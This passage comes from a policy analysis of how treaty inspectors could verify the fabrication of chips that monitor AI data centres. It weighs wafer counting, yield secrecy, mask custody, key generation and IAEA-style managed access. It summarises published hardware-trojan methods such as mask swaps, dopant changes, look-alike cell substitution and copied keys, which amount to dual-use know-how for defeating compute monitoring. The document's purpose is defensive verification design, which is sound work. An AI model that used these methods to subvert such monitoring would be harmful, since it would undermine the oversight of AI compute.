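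Commercial security won't necessarily fill the gap. Manufacturing Dive reports that a single high-end wafer can be worth more than $20,000, which is a good reason to guard wafers. But a $20,000 wafer that yields 2,500 working chips works out to $8 per chip, and a simple verification chip would probably cost less. A company therefore has little commercial reason to search its staff for individual chips.

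Counting inside the plant is better than counting at the gate. Until it is sawn, a wafer is a single object the size of a large dinner plate, and nobody can remove a die without leaving a hole or breaking the wafer. Inspectors can count 24 wafers in a sealed carrier at a glance. Keeping track becomes difficult once the wafer is cut into thousands of loose dies, so the parties could saw the wafers, sort the dies and destroy the rejects in one closed room, and check all people and containers entering or leaving. Searching a dozen people at one door is much more practical than searching a whole workforce.

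The parties can also make stolen chips less useful. Fei and Hsu both note that registering each product individually helps if someone can later block the missing ones. A data centre could refuse any verification chip whose key is not on a jointly agreed list. But a thief could still study a stolen chip, and a host that knew the secret keys could copy them into altered chips, so the parties would still need the closed room as well as registration.

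These measures suit a few dozen lots of verification chips. They would be much harder to apply to a cap, because wafers from a secret production line might never pass through the room. But someone smuggling accelerators has to move far more silicon to gain anything, and wafers are easier to spot than loose dies.

### Yield as a secret

The host may also refuse to declare its yield, because the figure determines what each chip costs to make and a rival could infer from it how well the process works. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a fatal defect is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. In the example lot, 60,000 out of 64,560 is a yield of 93 per cent. With a die of 0.25 square centimetres, that implies about 0.29 defects per square centimetre. A rival could therefore use the sensor's yield to estimate that an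 800-square-millimetre AI accelerator made on the same process would have a yield of only about 10 per cent, not counting chips the maker could rescue by switching off their faulty parts.

Using an older process for the verification chip would reduce the damage from disclosing yield, because inspectors could learn little about the newest production lines from its defect rate. Yield is also not completely secret, since customers who buy and test whole wafers already know the yield of their own products, though these customers are not usually foreign governments.

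Leaving the yield out of the declaration would not hide it, because an inspector who knows that 24 wafers went in and 60,000 chips came out can calculate it. The parties could instead agree in advance that each lot will deliver 55,000 chips. The host would pick 55,000 that passed and shred the other 9,560 dies, good and bad together, in front of the inspectors. The count would still add up to 64,560, and the inspectors would learn only that the yield was at least 85 per cent. They would have to do without the tester's map, which would reveal the yield, and rely on counting and looking at the dies themselves.

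In the example, this would lose the host 5,000 good chips, about 8 per cent of its usable output. That is a small loss for keeping the yield private if the chips are sensors worth a few dollars each, but if they are accelerators that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, the host would probably rather disclose the yield.

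## Which steps of wafer fabrication inspectors would have to watch

Accounting for every wafer in a lot does not rule out tampering during production. Inspectors cannot watch every machine for the months it takes to make thirty lots of verification chips, so they need to know at which steps a dishonest host could do the most damage and which changes they could still detect afterwards.

Most of what is known about hardware trojans comes from researchers who built their own. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported one in practice. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) groups the changes a fab can make to a finished layout into adding, removing and substituting parts. Adding parts is the hardest because the fab has to find empty space for them and connect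 them to something important.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scores the threat of a trojan at 10 if everyone involved conspires to insert it, 8 if everyone but the manufacturer does, and 6 if everyone but the designer does. The scores are only a ranking. Designers rank as the greater threat because they know which inputs almost never occur and can use them as triggers, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuitry that is easier to find. Under a treaty, however, the host's engineers would have studied the layout for months before approving it, so the host's factory could have the designer's knowledge too.

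### Mask data

The data that a mask shop receives differ from the approved layout even if the host is honest. The fab's software changes the shapes to compensate for the way light blurs small patterns, and it fills empty areas with dummy metal to keep the layers flat. A bit-by-bit comparison with the approved layout would therefore fail. Inspectors need a way to check the conversion without learning the fab's corrections, which are process secrets.

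A host could alter the layout before this conversion or the data after it. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, tested how much work it takes to alter a layout. They added a small circuit to each of four encryption units in a finished layout, which made the chip leak its secret keys through its power consumption. They then had the chip made in a 65-nanometre process (the number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer). The leak worked in every sample they tested, and they estimated that the whole attack would take a little over an hour.

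The added circuit can be as small as one gate among about 100,000, as *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) showed with a simple processor. The gate collects a little electric charge whenever a particular wire switches, and the charge leaks away in normal use. A program that switches the wire fast enough builds up enough charge to gain full control of the processor. A varied set of ordinary programs never triggered the attack on the fabricated chips. Power measurements didn't reveal it either, because the chip drew 19.5 to 22.6 milliwatts while running the attack programs, within the range of 16.6 to 23.7 milliwatts it drew while running ordinary ones.

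Yang and colleagues also doubted that anyone would spot the added gate under a microscope, since it looks like all the others. Inspectors with a reference design would have a better chance, because they would know that the spot should be empty. Replacing one component with another is harder to see than adding one. Chips consist largely of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform a simple operation. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied electron-microscope images of chips from four processes, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every process they found pairs of cells that do different things but look identical or nearly identical from the back of the chip. Usually one cell gives the opposite output to the other. They swapped such cells in the design files of a small processor and disabled the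 checks that keep ordinary programs away from protected functions, but they did not have the altered processor made.

One employee with access to the files could make a swap like this, and the rest of the staff would produce the altered chip without knowing it. An inspector on the factory floor would see normal production.

The parties can remove much of this risk when they design the chip. Dorschel and colleagues redid their 28-nanometre design without the nine most confusable types of cell. The chip grew by 0.013 per cent, and the penalty in speed and power was below 0.05 per cent. The host could still substitute a banned cell, but that cell would no longer resemble the one it replaced. Designers can also fill the empty space with working circuits that the factory tests, which leaves less room for additions. Yang and colleagues consider this expensive, because it hampers the wiring and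 works only if the tests cover everything. Filling the space this way should be easier on a small verification chip than on a large processor.

The fab usually supplies the standard cell library itself, which gives it another opportunity to tamper with the chip. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes a trojan hidden inside a standard cell. If designers use an altered cell from the start, the finished chip will match its layout. The parties therefore have to approve the contents of each cell along with the layout, and then freeze the library version.

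Once both sides have approved everything, each can keep a digital fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone edits a single shape. They can run the conversion on a computer that neither can use alone, and record every setting. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protected files, strict access controls and change logs as the first defences, ahead of any inspection of the silicon. Many mask shops already prepare the data twice and compare the results, but errors still get through, so inspectors should also check the finished masks.

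### Making and guarding the masks

A mask shop draws each pattern on a coated plate with a beam of electrons or a laser. A host could feed the machine different data, make an extra mask, or alter a finished one with the equipment shops use to repair defects. Each of these leaves a mask that inspectors can measure if they know it exists. Inspectors should therefore watch the masks being drawn, check each one against the data, and seal it in its case.

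A change to a mask can affect only some of the chips printed from it. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), the most advanced masks are limited to an area of under 900 square millimetres. Older printing machines have a similar limit on the area they print at once, which fits about 30 verification chips of 25 square millimetres. The machine repeats this block roughly a hundred times to cover a wafer. If a host altered only one of the 30 copies on the mask, about 2,000 of the 60,000 good chips in a lot would carry the change.

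If one of the 30 chip positions on a mask has been altered, inspectors who pick 30 chips at random have a 36 per cent chance of getting none from that position. If they take one chip from each position, the sample is certain to include an altered one. Mask shops can also compare the copies on a mask with each other, which reveals a change to one copy but not a change made to all 30.

Inspectors could check all the masks and still be deceived if the host swaps one before printing. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022) gives the example of a dishonest fab employee who uses a separate mask for a few of the smart cards in a batch. Taking apart several of the other cards would not reveal the change. The genuine mask would show no sign of the swap afterwards. The evidence would be in the altered wafers and perhaps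 in the printing machine's log, which the host controls.

Masks are well suited to joint custody. An older process might need about 30 of them, and each is used only for the supervised chip, so locking them up between uses would not delay other customers or expose their designs. The store could have two locks, like the equipment storeroom at Votkinsk, with each side holding one key. An inspector would go with each mask to the printing machine and watch it being loaded and removed. Masks occasionally need cleaning or repair, and inspectors would have to measure them again afterwards. Inspectors should keep the set until the other side has accepted the chips, in case of a dispute.

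Some plants have machines that draw patterns directly on a wafer with an electron beam, without a mask. These machines are far too slow to alter a whole order, but they could alter a few chips. Inspectors should find out whether the plant has one and make sure that the lots they are monitoring never go near it.

### Transistors and doping

Fabs dope silicon by implanting atoms in it, and the type of atom determines how a transistor behaves. In work presented by Becker (2013), researchers changed the type of atom in selected transistors so that parts of the circuit would always give the same output. They did this without adding components or moving wires. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reported that the researchers had tried this on Intel's design for a random-number generator. This is worrying for a verification chip, because if its random numbers are predictable,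 its secret key may be too.

Researchers soon found a way to detect what the headline had called "undetectable". In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) stripped a specially made chip down to the contacts, the lowest connections to the transistors, and could distinguish all four combinations of doping under an electron microscope. They estimated that photographing this layer takes up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of metal. Dorschel and colleagues still expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult, so a laboratory could do it for a few samples but probably not for many.

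Inspectors can often catch a change in doping earlier, at the mask. An implanting machine sprays the whole wafer, and a patterned film shields the areas that should not be doped. To alter only selected transistors, the host has to change this pattern, which comes from a mask. The masks for doping therefore need the same custody as the masks for wiring, although their patterns are simpler and a plant might treat them as less important.

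A host could also change how long or how strongly a machine treats the wafers, without altering the masks. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, worked out in theory but not tried, to make transistors wear out early in this way. The change would affect whole chips, some more than others. A state might use it to make the sensors in its data centres start failing after two years, when it could blame ordinary wear.

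Yang and colleagues point out that reconstructing the altered settings would mean destroying and measuring many chips. Testing for the effect of those settings would be easier. Fabs print small test circuits in the lanes between dies to check how the transistors came out, and engineers can run sample chips at high temperature and voltage to age them quickly. Inspectors could reject a lot whose sample chips aged too fast, though they would not learn which setting the host had changed.

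### Wiring, measurement and reprinting

A host could add, remove or reroute a connection in the wiring layers, and the next layer would cover the change. Since each wiring pattern comes from a mask, custody of the masks protects these layers too. Imaging the metal is also cheaper than imaging the doping.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could take samples midway through production instead of waiting for the finished chip. If they remove a wafer after the first layer of wiring, a laboratory has much less material to strip away before it reaches the transistors. This uses up one wafer in a lot of 25, or 4 per cent. It works best if the inspectors choose the wafer only after the step is complete. If the host used a second mask on five wafers in every lot, one wafer chosen at random would have a 20 per cent chance of being among them, but over thirty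 lots the inspectors would be almost certain to pick at least one. They would still have to watch or sample the later steps, since the host could alter the remaining wafers after the sample was taken.

The fab's own measurements are of limited help to inspectors. Machines measure line widths and layer alignment and look for defects, often by comparing neighbouring copies of the chip. This comparison would miss an unauthorised connection that appears in every copy. It might reveal that a second mask was used on part of a wafer, but the host runs the machine and could delete the result.

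The fab can reprint a bad pattern as long as it hasn't yet etched the wafer. Often only one or two wafers need this, and the fab takes them out of the lot and returns them later. A dishonest host could order a reprint to use another mask or to swap the wafer while it is away from the lot. Inspectors would have to treat each reprint as a new printing step and follow the wafers throughout. A simpler rule would be to destroy badly printed wafers, which would waste some silicon but remove a regular excuse for splitting the lot.

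### Moving and storing the wafers

Even with custody of the masks, inspectors would need an unbroken record of where the genuine wafers had been. A host government could have a second set of masks made in secret, run an altered lot at another plant, and swap some of those wafers for genuine ones. Each wafer has an identification mark, but anyone who can make the wafer can copy the mark.

Seals alone won't give inspectors an unbroken record of the wafers, because a carrier opens automatically each time it docks with a machine, which might happen 500 times before the lot is finished. Inspectors could seal a carrier in storage for a weekend, but between machines they would have to break and replace the seal several times a day. Cameras and readers at each machine's loading door are more practical. They would record the carrier's number and count the wafers going in and coming out. If a camera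 failed, inspectors would have a gap in the record, as the IAEA does when its cameras fail. They could then take one of the affected wafers apart or set them all aside.

The host might be able to swap a wafer inside a machine, out of view of a camera at the door. Some machines have room for spare wafers, and technicians open the machines for maintenance. An inspector should be present when a technician opens a machine holding wafers from the lot, and should look inside any newly serviced machine before the lot enters it.

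Inspectors do not yet have a general system they could adopt for tracing chips outside the plant. NIST (2026) reports that traceability emerged as the industry's main goal, both for the following year and for 2028–29, at an April 2025 workshop whose participants included Intel, AMD and Qualcomm.

### Testing, keys and release

Rekhi and colleagues regard testing as critical to security because chips with trojans can reach customers if somebody compromises the tests. The people who run the tester could pass a bad chip or reject a good one. If the chip has a power sensor, they could also falsify its calibration. Sensors vary slightly from chip to chip, so the factory usually measures a known signal with each one and stores a correction in the chip. If the host stores a correction that makes the sensor read 5 per cent low, the chip will match its layout exactly but its power readings will be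 wrong. Inspectors can find this by retesting some chips with their own reference signal, before and after packaging.

Many chips store such corrections, and often their secret keys, in fuses, tiny links that the factory can change only once. Other fuses permanently close the connections engineers use for testing. If the factory leaves one of these connections open, somebody may later be able to read or alter the chip's memory. Inspectors can check that the connections are closed by trying to use them.

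A copied key is much harder to detect. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors, lists correct manufacture and a key that nobody has leaked as separate assumptions. If an employee copies a key while storing it in a chip, the chip is identical to one whose key is still secret, so examining it under a microscope won't reveal the copying. The host could then produce false readings with valid signatures. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* also raises the question of whether inspection can establish that a chip's built-in keys are trustworthy.

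Preferably, nobody would handle the private keys. Each chip could generate its own and release only the matching public key, which lets others check signatures but not make them. Both sides would record the public keys as the chips leave the tester. The random-number generator would then be one of the most important parts of the chip to examine, since Becker and colleagues showed that one could be sabotaged. Each side could also feed its own random numbers into the chip, so that the key is unpredictable if either side is honest. This only works if the equipment doesn't record both contributions, so the whole operation should take place in a closed room under joint control.

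Baker and colleagues mention that the chip's designer usually also has the power to sign firmware updates. Whoever holds the signing key can change what the chip does after the inspectors have left. The fuses should therefore make the chip reject any update that lacks signatures from both sides, or reject all updates.

When the chips are ready to ship, inspectors seal the packages and check the count against the records. They should hold the lot until the laboratory has finished with its samples, since destroying 60,000 chips in a storeroom is much easier than removing them from data centres. Each side could also keep a few sealed chips from every lot to settle later disputes.

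### Setting priorities

For an order of thirty lots, with 30 masks and 500 steps, the work might look like this, starting with the most important:

| What to control | Occasions | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mask data and finished masks | One conversion, 30 masks | Alter all lots at once |
| Keys, fuses and corrections | 2 million chips, in one room | Let the host forge readings, without a physical trace |
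| Loading of masks | At least 900 | Alter selected wafers |
| Identity of wafers | About 15,000 machine visits | Replace genuine wafers with altered ones |
| Machine settings | About 15,000 machine visits | Make whole wafers less reliable |

The first two rows involve limited work in a few rooms, and the rest would be of little use without them. Inspectors who watched all 15,000 machine visits but neglected the mask data could certify two million altered chips. A state that fears the theft of a model more than unreported training would rank wafer identity higher, because one swapped wafer could be enough for a theft.

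Suppose inspectors staff three posts around the clock (the mask store, the printing area and the test room) while cameras cover the rest. With one inspector per post on each of three shifts, four months of this would take about 1,080 person-days, about as many as the IAEA would need to keep one inspector on every shift at Tokai for a year. Running several lots together would use the inspectors' time better, because the posts need the same number of people however many lots are in the plant.

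### Changes that nobody can see

A fab engineer might object that watching the machines would reveal little, because they follow recipes, which are lists of settings such as temperature, time, gas flow and dose. An inspector sees a technician, or more often a computer, choose a recipe by name, but cannot see what happens inside the closed machine. The host could edit the recipe overnight and restore it the next day. Reading the recipe would help only an inspector who knew what the settings should be, and recipes are among a fab's most closely guarded secrets.

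Scher and Thiergart rate the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. That seems reasonable for counting chips or guarding masks, but inspectors and cameras cannot detect what a machine does to a wafer behind its door, which is a good reason not to rely on observers alone.

It is hard to insert a trojan by changing a recipe. A recipe generally applies to the whole wafer, so changing it can make all the transistors a little slower or all the wires a little thinner, but it can't add a circuit to one corner of a chip. The host would need a pattern for that, and patterns come from the masks. The printing machine is a partial exception, since its recipe determines which mask it uses and where it prints. This is one reason to put an inspector there rather than at a furnace or a polishing machine.

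The host could also combine a recipe change with a weakness in the design. If two wires in the approved layout are so close that they touch when a setting is slightly off, the host could use that setting to choose whether they connect, without changing any mask. Reviewers can prevent this by requiring wider gaps than the fab's rules do. A verification chip made on an older process should have room for them.

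The remaining risk is mostly that chips will wear out early or measure badly, and inspectors can test for both. They can also ask the host to freeze its recipes for the order. As with the mask data, the plant's computer would give them a fingerprint of each recipe, and they could check that it stayed the same from lot to lot without reading the settings. A machine might report one recipe and run another, so this check is weaker than a seal on a mask. But if the recipes are constant, test results from one lot are better evidence about the next.

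Dorschel and colleagues are more pessimistic about a fab that is free to do anything. They write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker who is "essentially unrestricted", and they leave altered process settings out of their study. They consider a customer who sends a file abroad and gets chips back. Resident inspectors would be there to restrict the attacker. With the masks locked up and the wafers under watch, a dishonest host would have fewer options than the fab in most of this research.

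### A joint mask shop

The parties could also have someone other than the host carry out some steps. Mask making is the obvious candidate, because many fabs already buy masks from other companies. The US Defense Microelectronics Activity, which certifies suppliers of military chips, accredits mask makers separately from fabs, packaging plants and test companies, according to its *Trusted Supplier Program*. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* reports that the American mask maker Photronics received this accreditation in 2010, for processes down to 150 nanometres. The Pentagon was also looking for a second supplier of 14-nanometre masks, so that it would not depend on one.

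A joint mask shop would need machines that cost tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to justify for about 30 masks. The parties could instead hire an existing shop in a third country and have both sides' inspectors present for the few weeks the work takes. If a set of masks costs a million dollars, which is plausible for an older process, it adds 50 cents to the cost of each of two million chips. For another 50 cents per chip, the parties could order a second set from a different shop and compare the two.

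The fab would have to give its mask data, and possibly the rules it uses to correct for blurring, to a mask shop where a rival state's inspectors were working. It might accept this for an old process but refuse for a new one. The inspectors would still have to guard the masks once they reached the fab, because the host could otherwise print with different ones.

Taking over an entire fab would be far more expensive. The US National Security Agency opened its own fab in 1990 and later closed it because keeping it up to date cost too much, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The Pentagon then turned to commercial plants, where staff undergo background checks and some steps for military wafers are separate from the rest. Its current contract with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries is worth $3.1 billion over ten years (I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year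 Contract for Secure Chip Manufacturing*), though that covers access to the technology as well as security.

Even the Pentagon has limited influence over chipmakers. The National Academies conclude that as long as foreign companies lead the industry, the Pentagon can have a "trusted" chip or the most advanced one, but not both. They add that a leading fab cannot survive mainly on military orders, so the Pentagon will have to give up some of its usual security controls. Two governments ordering thirty lots of a cheap sensor would have even less to offer a leading fab, so they would do better to approach an older plant that needs the business.

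### Split manufacturing

In split manufacturing, one fab makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the upper wiring. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) explains that the first fab is usually advanced but untrusted, while the second is older and trusted. The upper wires are thicker, so the second fab can use an older process. Since the first fab never sees the complete circuit, it has trouble copying the design or working out where to put a trojan.

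Most of this benefit disappears under a treaty, because both parties have approved the complete layout and the host knows what the missing wires will connect. The secrecy is imperfect even in commercial use. Yang and colleagues cite research in which an attacker worked out up to 96 per cent of the missing wires from the rest of the chip. They also point out that splitting off some of the wires would not stop their own trojan, which sits among the transistors and changes a stored value directly. To stop it, the second fab would have to add nearly all the wiring, starting with the lowest and finest layer. In 2016 they knew of no chip made this way.

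Splitting the work would still keep the host from handling the upper wiring. But the inspecting party could then insert a trojan of its own, so the host would want inspectors at the second plant. This would resemble the exchange between Votkinsk and Magna and double the number of inspection posts. Half-finished wafers would also travel between countries, and a rival's engineers could examine the host's transistors.

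Semiconductor Engineering notes that the two fabs may have to share sensitive data, since the layers must line up and the materials must be compatible. If many chips fail, each fab can blame the other. When the article was published, the Defense Microelectronics Activity was building a plant in California to add wiring to chips begun elsewhere, but only down to 90 nanometres. That resolution might be good enough for a verification chip.

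Another approach is to split the design across two chips. *Securing Digital Systems via Split-Chip Obfuscation* (2020) proposes putting the most security-critical functions on a chip from a trusted fab and the rest on a chip from an advanced one, for buyers who can justify the cost of the second chip. If the trusted fab's process is much older, its chip can hold only a small share of the circuits. *Best of Both Worlds* (2018) studied stacking a 180-nanometre chip on a 45-nanometre one. The same circuits took about 12 times the area and 9 times the power on the older process, so the paper advises moving no more than about 8 per cent of the gates to it.

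A sensor that signs a few readings a second does not need an advanced process, so both chips could come from older plants. The inspecting party fears false readings, so it could make the chip that measures and signs. The host of the data centre fears theft, so it could make the chip that connects the measuring chip to the outside world and passes on only readings in an agreed format. The design still needs care, because the measuring chip could be built to hide information in its signatures or in the timing of its messages, and the connecting chip could be built to hold back readings. But the inspecting party would at least notice a missing reading more easily than a forged one.

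## Access rules that keep process secrets from resident inspectors

Foreign inspectors guarding the masks, the printing area and the test room would be inside a working fab for months. Inspectors at Votkinsk were barred from entering the plant, but a fab that lets them in needs rules on where they may go, what they may see and what they may write down. These rules are easier to agree on if most of the fab's secrets have no bearing on whether the chips are genuine.

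### What a fab protects, and from whom

Competitors would like to copy a fab's process. Customers could bargain harder if they knew what a chip costs to make, and the fab's equipment suppliers also sell to its competitors. A foreign government might use what it learned to help its own chipmakers, or to work out which of the fab's customers supply the military.

| Secret | Who could use it | Does an inspector need it to exclude a trojan? |
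|---|---|---|
| Recipes and machine settings | Competitors, machine makers | No, if the recipes stay the same and sample chips pass their tests |
| Corrections to the mask data | Competitors | Only the result, if the conversion runs on a jointly controlled computer |
| Contents of the standard cells | Competitors | Yes, for every cell in the chip |
| Changes the fab has made to its machines | Competitors, other machine makers | No, but inspectors must be able to check for hidden wafers |
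| List and arrangement of machines | Competitors, foreign governments | In part, because some machines can draw patterns without a mask |
| Yield | Competitors, customers | No, if the host delivers a fixed number of chips and destroys the rest |
| Other customers' chips | Those customers' competitors, foreign governments | No |

The standard cells are the hardest item to keep from inspectors, because a trojan can hide inside one. Fabs already share cell details with some customers under confidentiality agreements, at least for older processes. If a fab refuses to share them, the two sides' engineers could draw the few dozen cells that a simple chip needs, but they would still have to know the smallest shape the fab can print and the smallest gap it can leave between two shapes.

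The fab's contracts forbid it from revealing its other customers' secrets. Those customers are in the same position as Hercules at Magna, which had secrets at stake in a treaty it had not signed.

### The Tokyo Electron case

In April 2026, a court in Taiwan sentenced five people over trade secrets that went from TSMC to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies it with chipmaking machines. According to the indictment, as summarised by the Taipei Times (2026), a former TSMC engineer named Chen Li-ming, who had joined Tokyo Electron's marketing department, repeatedly asked two TSMC engineers for secrets between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025. Tokyo Electron allegedly copied the material and used it to improve its etching machines so that it could win orders for TSMC's newest process, called 2-nanometre. TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated, and filed a complaint on 8 July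 2025, about two years after the requests began.

The court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and fined Tokyo Electron 150 million Taiwan dollars ($4.8 million), according to Newsday (2026). Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that three TSMC employees received between two and six years. It also reports that this was the first such case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act and that the ruling can be appealed.

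The TSMC engineers could look up what Chen wanted. An inspector without access to the fab's computers sees only what is in front of him, so he would learn much less in the same two years. But Taiwan could imprison the engineers. If inspectors had the same immunity as those at Votkinsk and Magna, the host could only send them home, so it would have to rely on controlling what they see.

The case also suggests that a fab should object to inspectors with ties to machine makers as well as those with ties to other chipmakers. Tokyo Electron makes no chips that compete with TSMC's, but information about one customer's process was apparently enough to help it improve a machine.

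### The IAEA's secrecy rules

Industrial countries once had similar worries about nuclear inspectors, fearing the cost of inspections and the loss of proprietary information. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, the United States offered to accept IAEA inspections itself to show that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not suffer commercially. The offer was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty. A state that wants to send inspectors to a rival's fab could likewise open one of its own that uses a comparable process.

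*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), often called INFCIRC/153, contains the IAEA's standard terms and requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may share what it learns only with its Board of Governors and the staff who need it for their work. This gives a host far more protection than the INF rule, which let the inspectors' own government use whatever they reported.

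The agency may ask only for the information it needs. If a state considers a plant drawing particularly sensitive, the agency must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises and leave it there, as long as the agency can examine it again later. A fab could handle its standard cells this way, with a locked reading room and a digital fingerprint of each file.

A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors can then measure the nuclear material entering and leaving that area without watching the step itself. At a fab, this could work for a furnace, where counting 25 wafers in and 25 out would be enough. It would not work for a printing machine, because all 25 wafers could come out printed with the wrong mask.

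On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance, and they may read the accounting and operating records. If that isn't enough, the agency must consult the state about wider access. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even if the agency and the state are still in dispute.

The IAEA terms also limit how much time inspectors spend at a plant. A plant that handles plutonium can usually receive at most 30 × √E person-days of inspection a year, where E is the larger of its stock and its annual throughput, in kilograms. For one tonne, the limit is about 950 person-days. PFPF, the Japanese fuel plant, handled roughly that much a year but received about 184 person-days even before the IAEA reduced its visits. A fab's owner would probably want a similar limit, since inspectors learn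 more the longer they stay.

Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. If they want a machine stopped or a sample taken, they have to ask. The state may send escorts with them, as the INF hosts did, but the escorts must not delay them. A state can object to any inspector the agency proposes, but if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the matter goes to the Board.

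Under the secrecy rule, a rival government would receive the agency's conclusion but little of the evidence, and a government that fears sabotage might not accept that conclusion on trust. The parties could compromise on an international team that includes the rival's own citizens. These members would have to follow the agency's secrecy rules and could send home only an agreed report on each lot. The plant would still have to limit what they see, because they would remember it after they left.

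### Managed access

Baldwin's *A Systematic Approach for Implementing Managed Access at Sensitive Nuclear Facilities* defines managed access as special arrangements that protect sensitive information while still letting an inspection take place. The IAEA needed such arrangements after it discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Its Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can adopt on top of their existing agreements, lets inspectors into many more places, including some that hold no nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice.

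Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can ask for managed access for three reasons: to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety and security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. It can tell the agency in advance where it expects to need managed access. The state can choose how to protect a secret, but the arrangements must not stop the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the state is hiding no nuclear material or activity at that location.

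Article 15 requires the agency to have a strict system for protecting confidential information, with secrecy conditions in staff contracts and a procedure for dealing with leaks. The Board must approve the system and review it periodically. The preamble to the British version (UK Government, 2024) says the agency should limit its activities, and how often it visits, to what its purpose requires.

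The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a challenge inspection at another's site. The host may remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms to enter instead of seeing all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a particular area. Nearly all of these measures would be practical in a fab.

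Companies also need a way to claim protection for specific information. Under a rule of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, a company that wants special treatment for information going to the IAEA must identify the document or passage and give its full reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. Before production begins, a fab could submit a similar list of the information it wants protected, with reasons, which would leave fewer disputes to settle while wafers are held up.

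Baldwin warns that hosts often plan managed access too defensively or underestimate the time and effort it takes to prepare. At a fab, a rehearsal with the host's staff playing the inspectors would show which screens had been left uncovered.

### Inspecting a hall full of secret machines

An enrichment plant spins uranium gas at high speed in thousands of cylinders called centrifuges, which are piped together in groups called cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel could also make uranium for weapons if the operator changed how the cascades were connected or run, so inspectors had good reason to enter the cascade halls. But the design of a centrifuge is a commercial secret, and it could also help another country build a bomb. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

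In November 1980, the countries with gas centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) started the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that they took two and a half years to agree on an approach.

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), one of the American contributions, examined a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, which the government later cancelled. The study narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and ways of handling the equipment to 84, then grouped those into ten strategies. Inspectors who carried radiation detectors around the cascade floor would have to enter between once a week and once a month. With permanent detectors on the floor,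 they might enter only once a quarter to once a year. Detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall would require little or no entry, although inspectors might still have to go in occasionally to check that the strategy's assumptions held.

These estimates were preliminary, and Gordon and colleagues stress that nobody had yet established how well any of the strategies would work. But they clearly preferred fixed cameras to having a plant employee carry a camera while inspectors watched from outside. The employee could film the wrong place, and inspectors can check where a fixed camera points. For the same reason, inspectors at a fab should not accept a video tour led by the host's staff.

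They also favored placing instruments above the centrifuges, where an overhead crane ran, because instruments there would reveal less about the technology than instruments on the floor. A fab has a similar space below the ceiling, where wafer carriers travel on rails. Cameras at that height could follow the carriers while showing mainly the tops of the machines.

The project concluded on 4 February 1983 that inspectors should have "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, along with inspections outside them. In practice, inspectors have made roughly four to twelve surprise visits a year, and the operator has up to two hours to prepare before opening the hall. That is long enough to cover a sensitive part but too short to undo the piping changes needed to make uranium for weapons. Inspectors walk an agreed route, look for changes to the pipes, and can use an instrument that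 shows whether the uranium in a pipe is enriched above the permitted level.

According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the approach minimised the risk of revealing sensitive information and was supposed to apply equally to every country with the technology. Equal treatment mattered because an operator who kept inspectors out could otherwise have gained an advantage over one who let them in. But the six countries were commercial competitors on good political terms, and the inspectors worked for an international agency. A plant facing a hostile state's inspectors would have more reason to refuse them access.

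Brazil, which was not part of the project, wanted more protection. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant and refused to let the IAEA see behind them. After months of negotiation, the agency agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and connections while the centrifuges stayed hidden, which was possible because most of the evidence the inspectors needed was outside the machines.

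At a fab, surprise visits could not replace the guard on the masks, but they would help inspectors find things that take a long time to remove, such as an undeclared machine that draws patterns without a mask or an extra door into the test room. They might miss a box of duplicate wafers, which someone could easily carry out in two hours. If the host needs time to cover its equipment, inspectors should therefore be able to watch the exits while they wait.

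### Outsiders who already enter fabs

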